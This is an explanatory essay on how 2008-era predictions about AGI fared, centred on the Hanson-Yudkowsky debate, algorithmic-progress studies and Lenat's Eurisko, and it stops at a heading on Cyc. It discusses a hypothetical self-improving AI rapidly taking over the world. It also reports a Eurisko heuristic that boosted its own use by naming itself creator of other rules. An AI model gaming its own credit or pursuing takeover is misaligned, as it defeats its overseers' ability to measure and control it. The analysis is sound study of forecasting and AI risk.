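# Early predictions about what kind of system would become AGI, and how they fared

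## The predictions, who made them and how they can be scored

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine able to do most of the mental work that people do. Researchers have been trying to build it since the 1950s, and for most of that time they disagreed about what was missing. Before neural networks began to take over the field in 2012, the candidates included a few deep insights into how thinking works, a very large store of knowledge, neural networks themselves, raw computing power, software copies of human brains, assemblies of specialised modules, and a single general principle of prediction. Each was a research programme and also, even if its backers didn't call it one, a forecast about what the first generally capable machines would be. The AI systems of the 2020s allow a check on those forecasts, though a messy one.

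### AI around 2008 and the people arguing about it

The fullest record of the argument is a debate between the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. They held most of it in November and December 2008 on Overcoming Bias, a blog they shared, with guest posts by Carl Shulman and James Miller. In June 2011 they debated live for ninety minutes at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm. Yudkowsky's employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published the posts and a transcript of the live debate as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

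In 2008, Yudkowsky himself wanted to build a "seed AI", a program that would start out modest and then redesign itself, down to the machine code, so that each version was better at producing the next. His institute, then called the Singularity Institute, had openly sought donations to build it. He also argued that such a system would be a disaster unless its makers first worked out how to give it the right values, a project he called Friendly AI.

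Before teaching at George Mason University, Hanson spent nine years as a computer researcher. He approached AI as an economist would approach any technology, by asking how innovation had happened in the past, and he usually concluded that most of the value comes from many small improvements made by many people. He thought the first route to succeed would most likely be whole brain emulation, which means scanning a human brain in enough detail to run it as software. He called the result an "em".

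The field around them had no dominant design. Neural networks were out of fashion. Most AI researchers worked on narrow problems and made small improvements, while a small community still aimed at general intelligence and held its own conferences. Yudkowsky, who had attended some, found the designs presented there so different that he could hardly imagine any two of the systems sharing what they had learned. In the debate, both men mentioned these AGI builders mostly to complain about them. Yudkowsky thought they were trying to build intelligence without understanding it, and Hanson thought they spent too much effort rearranging the same few design ideas in systems that contained almost no knowledge.

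In December 2008 Yudkowsky listed five proposals for AGI then circulating, and their range suggests how open the question was. One was to buy a supercomputer that matched the brain's operations per second and run the best available neural network on it. The others were to wait for the Internet to become complex enough to wake up, to type in an enormous number of common-sense facts, to scan a brain and duplicate it part by part, and to rerun natural selection on a gigantic computer. He expected brain scanning and simulated evolution to work eventually, given enough resources, though evolution might need a computer the size of the Moon. He objected to all five because they let people believe in success without knowing how intelligence works.

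### What the systems that arrived are made of

A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units. Each unit multiplies each number it receives by a connection strength, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function to the units in the next layer. The connection strengths are the network's parameters, and they are set by training rather than by hand. In training, a computer runs an example through the network, measures how far the output is from the desired one, works out which way to move each parameter to shrink the error, and moves each one slightly that way. It then repeats this with more examples. Deep learning is the training of networks with many layers.

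A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next word or part of a word in a text. Most large language models use the transformer, a design from 2017. At each position in the text, a transformer computes how relevant each earlier position is and takes more information from the more relevant ones. During training it can do this for all positions at once, which suits graphics chips.

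Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Each FLOP is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. A common rule of thumb is six FLOP per parameter per piece of training text, so a network with one billion parameters that trains on twenty billion pieces needs about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Econlib's *Learning the Bitter Lesson in 2026* defines "scaling" as making models larger and training them on more data with more compute.

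In 2008, neither debater treated any of this as a serious picture of AGI, which is a large part of why their predictions are interesting and also why they are awkward to score.

### What the debaters agreed on, and their odds

Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed on more than the length of their argument suggests. Kaj Sotala's summary for the debate book repeats a list of shared views that Hanson drew up near the start. Both men thought that machine intelligence would have almost unprecedented impact and risk, and that it would more likely than not appear within a century, though progress up to then did not strongly suggest it would come in the next few decades. Both considered emulation and direct hand-coding feasible, and expected hand-coding to take a few big insights and many small ones. They agreed that mathematics and deep insight can beat crude trend-fitting, that long-run trends are still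 weak evidence about the future, and that somebody should be working on how to make such machines friendly.

They differed modestly on which route would get there first, with Hanson favouring emulation and Yudkowsky hand-coding. They disagreed much more about what both called "foom", a fast and local jump in which one AI goes from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful and leaves everyone else behind. Hanson put the chance of this below 1% and wrote that Yudkowsky seemed to put it above 10%. Both numbers are Hanson's, although Sotala later reported the second as Yudkowsky's own estimate. In his reply, printed in the book, Yudkowsky credited the idea to the mathematician I. J. Good and did not comment on the figure.

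By the end of 2008 Hanson had traced the disagreement to a distinction between architecture and content. He used "content" to mean a system's many small modular features, such as facts, skills, habits and useful expectations, and "architecture" to mean its most important and least modular features. If AIs improve mainly by accumulating content, and developers share much of it and follow common standards, the whole industry may grow very quickly, but it is hard to see how one project could get far ahead of the others. If architecture matters most, one team with the right idea might do so. Yudkowsky thought intelligence was mostly about architecture, in which he included some things that sound like knowledge, such as knowing to look for causes behind what one observes.

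In machine learning, "architecture" usually means only the layout of a network, and a transformer's layout takes a few pages to describe. Training puts everything else into the parameters. Some of that is plainly content in Hanson's sense, such as the capital of Peru, but some of it is general ways of working through a problem, which Yudkowsky could reasonably have called architecture. The same language model can therefore support either man's prediction, depending on where the reader draws the line between architecture and content.

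### Scoring a prediction that has no number on it

A forecast with a stated probability is simple to score in principle. If someone gave an event probability *p* and it happens, their surprise is log₂(1/*p*) bits. Hanson used this measure in the debate when Yudkowsky asked him how surprised he would be if his long-run series of growth rates did not continue. Hanson answered that he gave this a probability of between a quarter and a half, so he would be surprised by one or two bits.

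The same arithmetic works for the odds on foom. If a sudden jump happened, a 1% forecast would receive a penalty of about 6.6 bits, and a 10% forecast about 3.3. If it never happened, the penalties would be about 0.01 and 0.15 bits. A foom would therefore be strong evidence for Yudkowsky's odds over Hanson's, while its absence would favour Hanson's only slightly. The absence of a foom up to 2026 is even weaker evidence, because Yudkowsky expected the jump only once an AI had become good enough at improving itself.

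Even this prediction, which was central to the debate, is imprecise. Hanson described the claim as growth of more than twenty orders of magnitude in roughly a week. Yudkowsky replied that this did not sound right. He imagined some number of years to reach a critical point, then a gain of two to six orders of magnitude before the AI had advanced nanotechnology, and more after that. He also wrote that a foom lasting two years would support his argument just as well as one lasting a week. Judges could therefore score his prediction differently on the same events, depending on whether they allow him a week or two years.

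Most of the other claims in the debate have no probability attached. The usual way to score them is to imagine two people in 2008, one who fully believed Hanson and one who fully believed Yudkowsky, and ask which of them would have been more surprised by the following years. This surprise criterion works on almost any claim definite enough to rule something out, but it leaves the judge a lot of freedom, because the judge has to decide what each view implied about systems its holder never imagined, already knowing the outcome. It helps to choose one document in advance and score the claims made repeatedly in it, instead of collecting each man's best or worst lines from twenty years of writing. The debate book is a good candidate. Someone still has to decide how much weight to give each claim, and the points on which the two men agreed can't show which of them predicted better.

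### The verdicts so far

The earliest verdicts were on the arguments, because there were few outcomes to judge yet. When Yudkowsky and Hanson debated at Jane Street, the audience voted on whether the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their new world than the first movers in farming and industry had. Before the debate, 45 people sided with Yudkowsky, who said yes, and 40 with Hanson. Afterwards the vote was 32 to 33, with many more undecided. Hanson noted that he had "won" but that people could probably infer little about him from this, because contrarians usually win such votes.

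The statistician Olle Häggström, by contrast, wrote in *Reading the Hanson-Yudkowsky debate* (2013) that he did not know who was right but found Yudkowsky somewhat more convincing through most of the book. He thought the two differed in how they reason. Hanson extends past trends, while Yudkowsky reasons from mechanisms to things that nobody has yet seen. Häggström was unimpressed by Hanson's main trend, which rests on only three historical jumps in growth (the arrival of humans, farming and industry).

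Ten years later, in 2023, a claim-by-claim count using the surprise criterion put Hanson a little ahead. It went against him on Cyc, a hand-built database of common-sense facts that he had admired, and in his favour on the importance of computing power and on how easily AI developers would share their advances. The margin depends on how much weight each claim gets. Weighting Cyc heavily can bring the two men level, while giving more weight to computing power can put Hanson well ahead.

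Other readers of the same book thought Yudkowsky did better than Hanson, and Yudkowsky has said so himself. One of them granted that Yudkowsky had been wrong to dismiss simple networks at large scale, but thought the rest of his case could be repaired and did not see how to defend Hanson's. Another was amazed that anyone could look at a decade of deep learning and call Hanson vindicated, and noted that Hanson himself was not claiming victory.

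Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, took a middle position. He wrote *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* to draw attention to the weaker parts of Yudkowsky's record, but in the discussion that followed he declined to defend the view that Hanson had done very well. He thought Hanson had been too favourable to Cyc and too keen on systems with many different modules. He did credit Hanson's more abstract view that computing power and content, meaning data, are central. He found it hard to defend Yudkowsky's confidence that a small team with mid-2000s computers could turn a few deep insights into an AI that takes over the world.

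Garfinkel also argued that the growth in concern about AI since Yudkowsky started is not evidence that Yudkowsky forecast well, though his admirers count it as a success for him. Garfinkel gave the example of someone who in 2020 put the chance of full-scale nuclear war within five years at 50%. Most people raised their own estimates after Russia invaded Ukraine, though not to anywhere near 50%, and the increase does not show that the 50% was well judged.

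A more radical complaint is that trying to score these predictions is misconceived. If people still argue about how a prediction came out after its time has passed, perhaps it was never a forecast, just a statement vague enough to look right afterwards. This seems too harsh for the predictions as a whole, since hardly anyone now disputes how Cyc fared. But it fairly describes some of the most quoted claims, including the one about how few insights AGI would need, where the two sides cannot agree on what would count as an insight.

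The scores also depend on whether AGI has already arrived. The strongest systems of late 2026 belong to families such as OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. They are large neural networks that grew out of language models, and their makers now also train them to carry out long tasks with software tools. Some people already call the best of them AGI, and others disagree. If they are not yet AGI and one or two new ideas close the remaining gap, several points that now go to Hanson would have to go to someone else.

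## The expectation that a few deep insights would be enough

In the debate, Yudkowsky defined an insight as a piece of knowledge that makes many problems easier to solve. His standard example was calculus, because it makes much of physics easier. He told a parable about creatures that evolve the ability to add five to a number, then a separate ability to add six to odd numbers, and so on, until they have so many special cases that general addition would no longer help them survive. He thought evolution works this way because it proceeds by small changes to what already exists, while a person who understands addition can skip the special cases. Hanson and Yudkowsky both expected hand-built AI to need some insights of this kind, but they disagreed about how powerful the undiscovered ones were and what would happen to the first team that had them.

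### From an insight to a takeover

In Yudkowsky's account, a small team discovers what everyone else is missing about how intelligence works. This insight makes many problems easier at once, so the team suddenly gains an advantage over rivals who lack it. The team then builds a program that starts out knowing very little but learns well.

Yudkowsky expected the program's growth to change character once it could do AI research. Its programmers might ask it for a better method of storing and retrieving memories, which would be an ordinary problem for it, much like writing a chess program. But the program stores its own memories by some such method, so if it finds a better one, it can rewrite itself and work on the next problem with a better memory. Humans have never done this. Writing and science improved how they use their brains, but didn't change the learning machinery that evolution gave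 them.

Yudkowsky compared a program starting to improve its own code to an investor starting to reinvest the interest on a bond instead of spending it every year. To illustrate how sudden the change could be, he used the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each splitting atom set off 1.0006 others on average, and the reaction doubled every two minutes, but at 0.9994 it would have died away. He granted that the analogy is inexact, since a program can't apply the same improvement to its code twice and has to invent a new one each time.

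So on this account, people must find enough insights to build the first good learner, which must then find more by itself, fast enough that nobody else catches up.

### Why Yudkowsky thought there were about ten left

In the live debate of 2011, he estimated that filling the remaining gaps would probably take about ten more insights the size of the computer scientist Judea Pearl's account of causality. One could arrive at such an estimate, he said, by reading through *The MIT Encyclopedia of Cognitive Sciences* and Pearl's book on probabilistic reasoning, then asking how many more insights of that size were needed. He was sure that the number wasn't one or a thousand and doubted that it was a hundred, but he admitted that this was one of his more intuitive judgements.

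A few minutes later Hanson objected that an AI in a basement would need a whole series of powerful architectural insights to beat the rest of the world, and Yudkowsky replied that it seemed more like one or two. That reply is compatible with his earlier figure of ten, which was his guess at how much people still had to understand before they could build a general intelligence. With "one or two" he was guessing how large a lead in design a mind needs to outcompete everything that lacks it.

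His first argument that a few insights would be enough was the small size of the human genome. He said it holds about 750 megabytes, at least 90% of which is almost certainly junk, and its roughly thirty thousand genes have to build the whole body as well as the brain. The cerebral cortex has only 52 major areas on each side. He considered the brain's design simple compared with Windows Vista, Microsoft's 2007 operating system, though he thought the brain makes far better use of its complexity.

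This argument limits how complex the design can be, but the limit is fairly high. Ten per cent of 750 megabytes is 75 megabytes, which as plain text would fill about 75 long novels. Thousands of small tricks could fit into that. The genome also limits only what a brain starts with, not how much it has to learn afterwards. Someone who accepts every figure can still believe in a compact learning system made of many separate devices, so the estimate of ten depends on Yudkowsky's reading of cognitive science.

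The chimpanzee argument is better. Human and chimpanzee ancestors separated about five million years ago, which Yudkowsky considered far too recent for evolution to have built major new brain machinery since. In a species that reproduces sexually, complicated machinery has to spread one piece at a time. If it needs ten genes and half the population carries each one, only about one individual in a thousand (1 in 2¹⁰) has all ten. Brain scans also show almost the same areas in both species, some of them larger in humans. Yudkowsky put the human brain at about three times the size expected for a primate of human size, and the prefrontal cortex at six times.

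Chimpanzees contribute nothing to science and almost nothing to the economy, though their design differs only slightly from that of humans. Yudkowsky reasoned that if so small a change had such large effects, another of the same size could produce a mind that leaves humans equally far behind. He added that evolution, which has no insights, had reached the human level without any sign of diminishing returns. It didn't take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Homo habilis* to *Homo erectus*.

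This evidence supports a weaker conclusion than Yudkowsky drew. It shows that a modest change to a brain can have enormous consequences, but not that the change was anything like an insight. Larger versions of the same brain areas seem more like a bigger model than a new idea. He warned against equating the two, and pointed out that four chimpanzees don't add up to one human, but a single comparison between two species can't separate the effect of size from the effect of design.

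### Thousands of small insights

Hanson's favourite counterexample was Douglas Engelbart, the American engineer who saw in 1962 that computer tools could help people build better computer tools. His team built a working hypertext system and in 1968 demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and networked documents. Hanson thought that if a head start on a few deep ideas could ever set off a runaway process, it should have done so here. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team broke up. Hanson doubted that seeing modern software would have helped Engelbart avoid this, because useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and the small ones usually accumulate across a big community of builders and users.

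He accepted that some insights are much larger than others, and guessed that they follow something like a power law, with many that help on a narrow range of problems and a few that help on a very wide one. The guess was sensible, but it fits either man's conclusion. In a power law, the share of insights with a value above *s* falls off as *s* to the power −α. If α is below 1, the few largest insights make up most of the total value, and if α is well above 1, the value is spread over many. Their disagreement was therefore about the size of α, and neither man had data on it.

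In 2010 Hanson added a comparison between minds and cities. The land around New York is worth trillions of dollars because of how the city is organised, and nobody understands at a deep level why it works so well. If a group of geniuses claimed to have a mathematical theory of cities, and planned to build a perfect one and use the profits to take over the world, people would not worry. They know that a city works by getting lots of details right, and that its parts depend on each other in ways no planner fully grasps. Hanson thought minds also work this way and improve best gradually.

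Hanson also tried to quantify the insight view. He supposed a series of twenty deep insights, each of which doubled the system's effectiveness and gave the project just enough extra ability to find the next. The total gain would be 2²⁰, or about a million, which he called "nowhere near enough" for the takeover that Yudkowsky described.

Whether twenty insights are enough, if each brings one doubling, depends on the target. Hanson's figure of more than twenty orders of magnitude takes about 67 doublings. The two to six orders that Yudkowsky expected before advanced nanotechnology take between seven and twenty, so by Yudkowsky's account Hanson's twenty insights would have been just about enough. Hanson's stronger objection is that a chain reaction needs insights close enough together that each one brings the next within reach. He asked what evidence there was for such a sequence in AI research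 or in evolution.

### Hanson's replies of 2011

After the live debate Hanson listed six reasons that Yudkowsky had given for believing in powerful undiscovered insights, and answered them all.

Two of Yudkowsky's arguments were about human minds. The first was that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, which might suggest a single underlying feature that some brains have more of. Hanson thought the correlation could come from capable people marrying each other, from skills that reinforce one another, or from some general property of brain chemistry. He saw little reason to believe clever people have a piece of architecture that others lack. Yudkowsky also pointed to the many known errors in human reasoning as a sign that a better design is possible. Hanson replied that every mind has to trade accuracy against speed and resources, and that it isn't clear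 how much these errors hurt people in typical real choices.

His answer to the chimpanzee argument was culture. Humans had more precise language, free hands and a wider range, so they could pass on more of what they learned and had more use for it. He argued that culture brings only minor benefits until there is enough of it to sustain itself, and then very large ones. Latecomers to farming and industry gained a lot from those who got there first, but chimpanzees gained nothing from humans because they couldn't copy them or trade with them. Chimpanzees can't work as scientists, but neither can people of low intelligence, and nobody supposes that those people lack some special architecture. Chimpanzees don't do simple jobs because, like most animals, they refuse to take orders.

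Yudkowsky had also cited the invention of science, which sped up progress in many fields at once. Hanson answered that science became possible when enough people were communicating, and that it needed no change to anyone's brain. He thought others had probably tried something similar earlier, but on too small a scale. Hanson also gave little weight to AGI researchers' focus on architecture, because they were a tiny community and most AI researchers spent their time collecting small insights.

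The reply about culture matters most, because the success of humans over chimpanzees was Yudkowsky's best evidence. Culture explains most of what happened after language appeared, but it explains less well how language appeared. In the live debate, Hanson had already granted that some architectural change might have made language possible, and that such a change would have been powerful. His question was how many more such changes remained. Yudkowsky thought one or two would be enough, so the exchange did not change either position much.

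Hanson also gave his own reasons. Economists who study innovation find that most of its value comes from many small improvements, and that the rare wide-ranging ones usually need many small ones to support them. He expected intelligence to show an extreme form of this pattern because it covers almost every mental task. The older AI researchers he knew had also seen few really new architectural ideas.

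### Measuring where the progress came from

Neither man could check his view in 2011. Researchers can now test part of it by retraining small models with old and new methods and comparing them.

The most direct test is *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025). They started from an earlier estimate that better algorithms made training language models about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, and tried to identify which changes were responsible. They measured each change by its compute-equivalent gain. If a new method needs one tenth of the training compute to match what an old method achieves with a given amount, its gain at that amount is 10×.

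In their first experiments, they took a small transformer and swapped out one component at a time, such as the function each unit applies, the way the network represents word order, or the procedure that adjusts the parameters. They then measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same error. For most components, the difference was less than 2×. They also compared the full modern design with the long short-term memory network (LSTM), the standard design for language before the transformer, which reads text in order and carries a running memory forward. At this small scale, all the improvements they tested, including the transformer itself, together reduced the compute needed by a factor of only 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap.

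Even with generous allowances for better data and other factors they didn't test, Gundlach and colleagues could reach only about 76×, far short of 22,000×. Their second set of experiments suggests where the rest came from. They trained a modern transformer, an early-style transformer without four of the later refinements, and an LSTM, each in a range of sizes up to 20 or 30 million parameters. The two transformers improved at nearly the same rate as they grew, so the later refinements helped about as much at every size. The LSTM fell further behind as it grew, needing 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach one level of error, 29 times as much to reach a lower level, and by extrapolation about 77 times as much at the compute levels of 2017. Earlier estimates of the gain from switching from LSTMs to transformers were broadly similar, at 60× and 20–50×.

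Dividing compute better between a larger network and more training text also became more valuable with scale. An influential 2020 rule allotted too much to the network, and a 2022 study that trained a model named Chinchilla found that network size and training text should grow together. The table gives the estimated gains at the compute of a notable 2023 model, about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. The third column converts each factor into doublings, the unit of Hanson's sum.

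| Change | Compute saved by 2023 | Doublings | Share of doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352× | 8.5 | 72% |
| Chinchilla's split between network and text | 3.7× | 1.9 | 16% |
| All the smaller changes counted | 2.6× | 1.4 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360× | 11.7 | 100% |

This should surprise anyone who fully believed Hanson in 2011. If many small insights had produced most of the gains, the third row would be the largest, but it is the smallest. The total is 6.5× smaller than the original 22,000×, and many small innovations might make up the difference. Even if they make up all of it, the two large changes still account for about 72% of the doublings. The original estimate may also be too high. Gundlach and colleagues mention an argument that correcting a statistical bias would lower it by about a factor of ten, which would leave no gap to explain.

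The exact shares are uncertain. The 2023 figures extrapolate a trend in tiny models across several orders of magnitude, so a small error in the LSTM's rate of improvement would change them a lot. The two changes still had a majority when the researchers varied the gap between the rates by 25% in either direction. Nobody may have tuned large LSTMs as carefully as people have tuned transformers. The shares also depend on the starting date, because a count from 2012 leaves out the invention of the LSTM and of neural network training.

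Whether the transformer counts as one insight is also debatable. Translation systems already used attention, its central mechanism, and other kinds of networks already used several of its other parts. The 2017 design showed that a whole language model could be built from these parts without a running memory. Yudkowsky would presumably call that an insight, while Hanson could call it another rearrangement of older ideas, which he said architectural novelties usually turn out to be.

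The experiments give less support to the next step of Yudkowsky's argument, the brain in a basement. A team with the transformer and very little compute would have gained a factor of about eight, and might not have realised what it had. The factor of several hundred appeared only as compute budgets grew. MIT FutureTech's *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*, a summary from the group behind the experiments, suggests that what looks like algorithmic progress may come more from growing compute than from many incremental innovations. This counts against Hanson's view that progress comes from many small improvements.

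### Do the small improvements add up to more?

Some people who know the industry well would give a much higher estimate for the small improvements. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in 2025 that every leading AI company regularly finds "compute multipliers", often of about 1.2×, sometimes about 2×, and occasionally about 10×. He guessed that together they now improve efficiency by about 4× a year. The mix of sizes he describes is very close to the distribution Hanson guessed at in 2008, in which small insights are common and large ones rare.

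In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes disputes the total. He reads Amodei as implying a gain of at least 3,000× over seven years in which everybody was already using transformers. He estimates that improvements to the core learning method since 2018, beyond the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, come to perhaps 10×. He suspects that Amodei counts some things twice. If a company buys more chips, finds it can now use only 40% of their capacity, and gets back to 60% through clever engineering, an insider might record an algorithmic gain of 1.5×, but an outsider who already counts the new chips would see no gain.

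Byrnes says he has no experience training language models, and he takes many of his figures from Gundlach and colleagues, so his agreement with them isn't independent confirmation. He does offer one check of his own, a comparison of training costs. OpenAI trained GPT-2 in early 2019 for about $43,000, and a recent program called nanochat matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73, about 600 times cheaper. Byrnes suggests that this drop could come from 6× cheaper hardware, 5× better learning methods, 2.5× engineering that suits the program to its chips, and 8× better training text. These factors do multiply to 600, but he chose them to fit and didn't test them one by one, so they show only that his account is possible.

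The 8× for text points to a problem with the whole exercise, which is that gains credited to algorithms may come from data. Beren Millidge argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that this is true of much of what forecasters count as algorithmic progress, though he presented this as a judgement from experience without detailed evidence. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also calls "algorithmic progress" something of a misnomer, because the term covers gains from both algorithms and data. If they are right, a good part of the improvement since 2012 came from collecting better training data, rather than from either a few deep insights or many shallow ones. That is closer to what Hanson meant by content.

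*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes progress at the frontier mainly to larger training runs. Over the period it covers, algorithmic improvements that developers share raised efficiency by 7.5×. This modest figure is of the same order as Byrnes's, although the two don't measure quite the same thing.

None of these estimates fully accounts for the changes that came after the basic training on text. Developers have learned to adjust models using human judgements of their answers, and to train them to reason at length by rewarding correct solutions. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was worth about as much as ten times the initial training compute, though it made each use of the model much more expensive. Someone who believes in deep insights could count the transformer, learning from human judgements and training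 for reasoning as three of the ten, while someone who believes in small improvements could reply that each took years of tinkering before it worked well. The measurements can't settle this because they cover only how much a change saved, not how deep an idea it was.

### Few insights, simple designs and a runaway leader

People who say that the transformer proved Yudkowsky right usually combine three claims: that only a few insights separate ordinary software from general intelligence, that the resulting system will have a simple design, and that the team with the insights will pull far ahead of everyone else. Each could be true even if the other two were false.

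The claim about simple designs has done best. Malte Skarupke's *How LLMs Keep on Getting Better* (2026) points out that the source code of a modern open language model still looks very much like the 2017 transformer, a stack of just three kinds of component. Most proposals for radically different designs have had little effect on the models people use. Hanson's comparison with a city did badly as a prediction about what programmers would write, but it is a better description of the trained network, whose billions of parameters depend on each other in ways that nobody fully understands.

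But a simple design can still come from many small insights. Skarupke adds that almost everything in the 2017 design has changed in its details, and that the models keep improving because people work on a hundred different improvements at once. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, described the improvement from GPT-3 to GPT-4 in similar terms. Many of these changes probably help in ways the table doesn't measure, which would reconcile these accounts with the small shares it shows. Gundlach and colleagues note that some refinements which save little compute make training far more stable, and that others save time or energy without changing the number of operations. Such changes may have been necessary for building large models at all, in which case judging Hanson by compute saved gives him too little credit.

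The claim about a runaway leader has done worst. Researchers at Google invented the transformer and published it, and other companies built on it within a few years. It was the most valuable single change anyone has measured, but it didn't give its inventors lasting control of the field. Private knowledge still matters. The study of developers' "secret sauce" found differences of up to 61× in the compute that developers needed to reach the same capability, and suggests that technology may spread more slowly than people often assume. A factor of 61 is nearly six doublings, or six of Hanson's twenty insights. Developers have apparently had advantages of this size over some of their competitors, yet the most capable models have still come mainly from those with the most compute.

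All this concerns teams of people, and Yudkowsky expected the real separation to begin only once an AI was doing the research itself, but the measurements have some bearing on that case too. Economists often model an AI's capability as *C* = *A* × *T*, where *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is training compute. If this is right, an AI that makes its algorithms a thousand times better becomes a thousand times more capable on the computers it already has. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) rejects this formula because past improvements have mostly favoured large scale. It considers an extreme alternative in which better algorithms help only as long as there is enough compute to exploit them. An automated researcher could then make a major theoretical advance but get little benefit from it until more chips were available.

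That would be a serious obstacle to a takeover within weeks if future insights resemble the transformer in this respect, but they may not. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes that the same evidence can form part of a plausible argument for or against a rapid software-driven explosion, depending on one's other assumptions.

### The insight that may still be missing

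The remaining defence of Yudkowsky's position is that large language models don't settle whether it is right. Byrnes, who made this case at length in 2025, thinks that language models get most of their power from imitating human writing, that imitation will take them only so far, and that AGI will come from a different kind of learning algorithm that nobody has found yet.

Byrnes's evidence that a general learning algorithm exists is the human brain, and his argument is a more detailed version of Yudkowsky's. The cortex consists of about a hundred million repeating units with broadly similar wiring, and Byrnes thinks it is more or less one general learning algorithm that starts out knowing nothing. The whole brain's design must fit in a small genome, and little evolution separates humans from chimpanzees. Yet with this same design, unmodified, humans invented farming, science and rockets,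 none of which their ancestors needed on the savannah. Byrnes expects that once researchers understand the algorithm, a system using it could learn almost any job by itself, as a person does, without anyone first assembling examples of that job.

He also argues from the recent measurements that if the transformer left only about 10× of further improvement to find, researchers get close to the limit of a new method quickly. The history of language models would then be evidence against a long period of gradual improvement after the next breakthrough. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* he adds two reasons why the next method should mature even faster. He expects it not to depend on training data for its abilities, and to need very little compute to get from nothing to AGI, so researchers could try new versions rapidly. He doesn't regard the analogy with language models as very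 strong evidence, and the whole argument depends on the new method existing.

A much more powerful approach could still exist, despite the common objection that somebody would have found it by now. Byrnes concedes that very profitable breakthroughs rarely come years after they first become possible, but it does happen, as with wheeled suitcases. Others object that several rivals to the transformer have matched it without clearly beating it, which suggests that the remaining gains come from scale. But all those rivals learn from text in much the same way, so they may share a limit that a different kind of learner wouldn't have.

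The better reply is that even if the algorithm exists, its first version would probably be inefficient and incomplete, because new methods nearly always are. Researchers would see it do something interesting while it was still well short of a human expert. They would combine it with language models, which already contain a great deal of knowledge, and companies with far more money than its inventors would start improving it. By the time anyone had the complete version, weaker ones would have been in use for a while, and the new AI would have to outcompete a world that already had them. On this view, a deep insight could still come and speed up progress considerably without taking any small group from obscurity to dominance in a few weeks.

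The transformer's history fits this reply fairly well, since its advantage was modest in small models and grew as people scaled it up. Byrnes can answer that his algorithm wouldn't need such scaling, and that the weak versions might exist only briefly, as toy models in obscure papers, before the strong one arrives. That is possible, but his case then depends heavily on the new method needing very little compute, which nobody can check until someone builds it. His claim that imitation limits how capable language models can become is also weaker than it was. Developers now train these models with rewards for solving problems whose answers a computer can check, which lets a model discover methods that weren't in its training text.

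In 2025 Byrnes gave the example that AGI should be able to found a company and build it up to a billion dollars a year in revenue with no human help, which existing systems could not do. If a descendant of today's language models does that without a new kind of learning algorithm, Byrnes was wrong about what existing systems lacked. If a small group produces a different kind of learner that overtakes the language models within months, Yudkowsky should regain much of the credit he has lost since 2012.

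## The expectation that AI would need a large store of knowledge

Hanson emphasized knowledge instead of deep insights, and he took much of his case from the American computer scientist Douglas Lenat (1950–2023). Lenat built a learning program called Eurisko and then spent almost forty years on Cyc, a huge hand-written store of common sense. In 2008 Yudkowsky wrote that Eurisko might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI ever built, and that Lenat had built it before he "started wasting his life on Cyc". Hanson thought that anyone who rated Eurisko so highly should take seriously the lesson Lenat drew from it.

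### Eurisko and Lenat's lesson

Eurisko grew out of the Automated Mathematician (AM), the subject of Lenat's 1976 doctoral thesis. AM looked for interesting mathematical ideas by making small changes to ones it already had. It stored each idea as a short program in Lisp, a programming language then popular in AI research. For example, one such program might check whether two lists are identical by comparing their first items and then doing the same with the rest. Without the comparison of items, the program checks only whether the lists are the same length, which is close to the idea of a number.

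AM eventually stopped producing good ideas because, as Lenat explained in *EURISKO* (1983), it couldn't find new heuristics, or rules of thumb about what to try next, for the new areas of mathematics it had opened up. He first assumed that a program could discover heuristics the same way it discovered mathematical concepts. But small changes to the Lisp code of a good heuristic almost always produced a useless or harmful rule. Lenat concluded that AM had worked only because Lisp suits mathematics so well that a small change to one useful definition often produces another.

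He therefore changed the form of heuristics in Eurisko, where every concept was a unit with labelled slots. The unit for the union of two sets had a slot for its worth, with the value 650, and another that listed what kinds of thing it was. A heuristic had dozens of slots for its conditions, actions and other properties, so changing one slot usually produced another rule that made sense. The program worked in three nested loops, choosing a topic, such as number theory, then a task within it, such as finding prime palindromes, and then a heuristic that might help.

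Eurisko's best-known success was in Traveller, a science-fiction game with a competition for designing fleets of warships. The Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko the Computer with a Mind of Its Own* describes the unit for an energy gun, whose slots identified it as both an offensive and a defensive weapon and pointed to another unit for its firing range. Eurisko designed a fleet by simulating many battles, and Lenat won the competition with it. According to Altair and Dixon-Luinenburg's short history of the program on the Alignment Forum, the organisers changed the rules a week before the next year's competition and Lenat won again. They then told him they would cancel the event if he entered a third time. Lenat had guided the program closely, and he gave himself about 60% of the credit for the first win.

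Eurisko was much less successful at improving itself. One heuristic inserted its own name as the creator of other, useful heuristics, which led the program to use it more often. Lenat also stored the three loops as units so that the program could rewrite them, but its changes always caused bugs.

A person also had to enter many new concepts and starting heuristics for every new subject. Lenat took this to mean that programs learn slowly because they know so little. Yudkowsky thought Eurisko lacked the kind of insight that lets people skip most of a search. The history is compatible with both views, because a program that makes progress only after someone enters the basics of each field may know too little or may just be a poor learner.

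### How Cyc works

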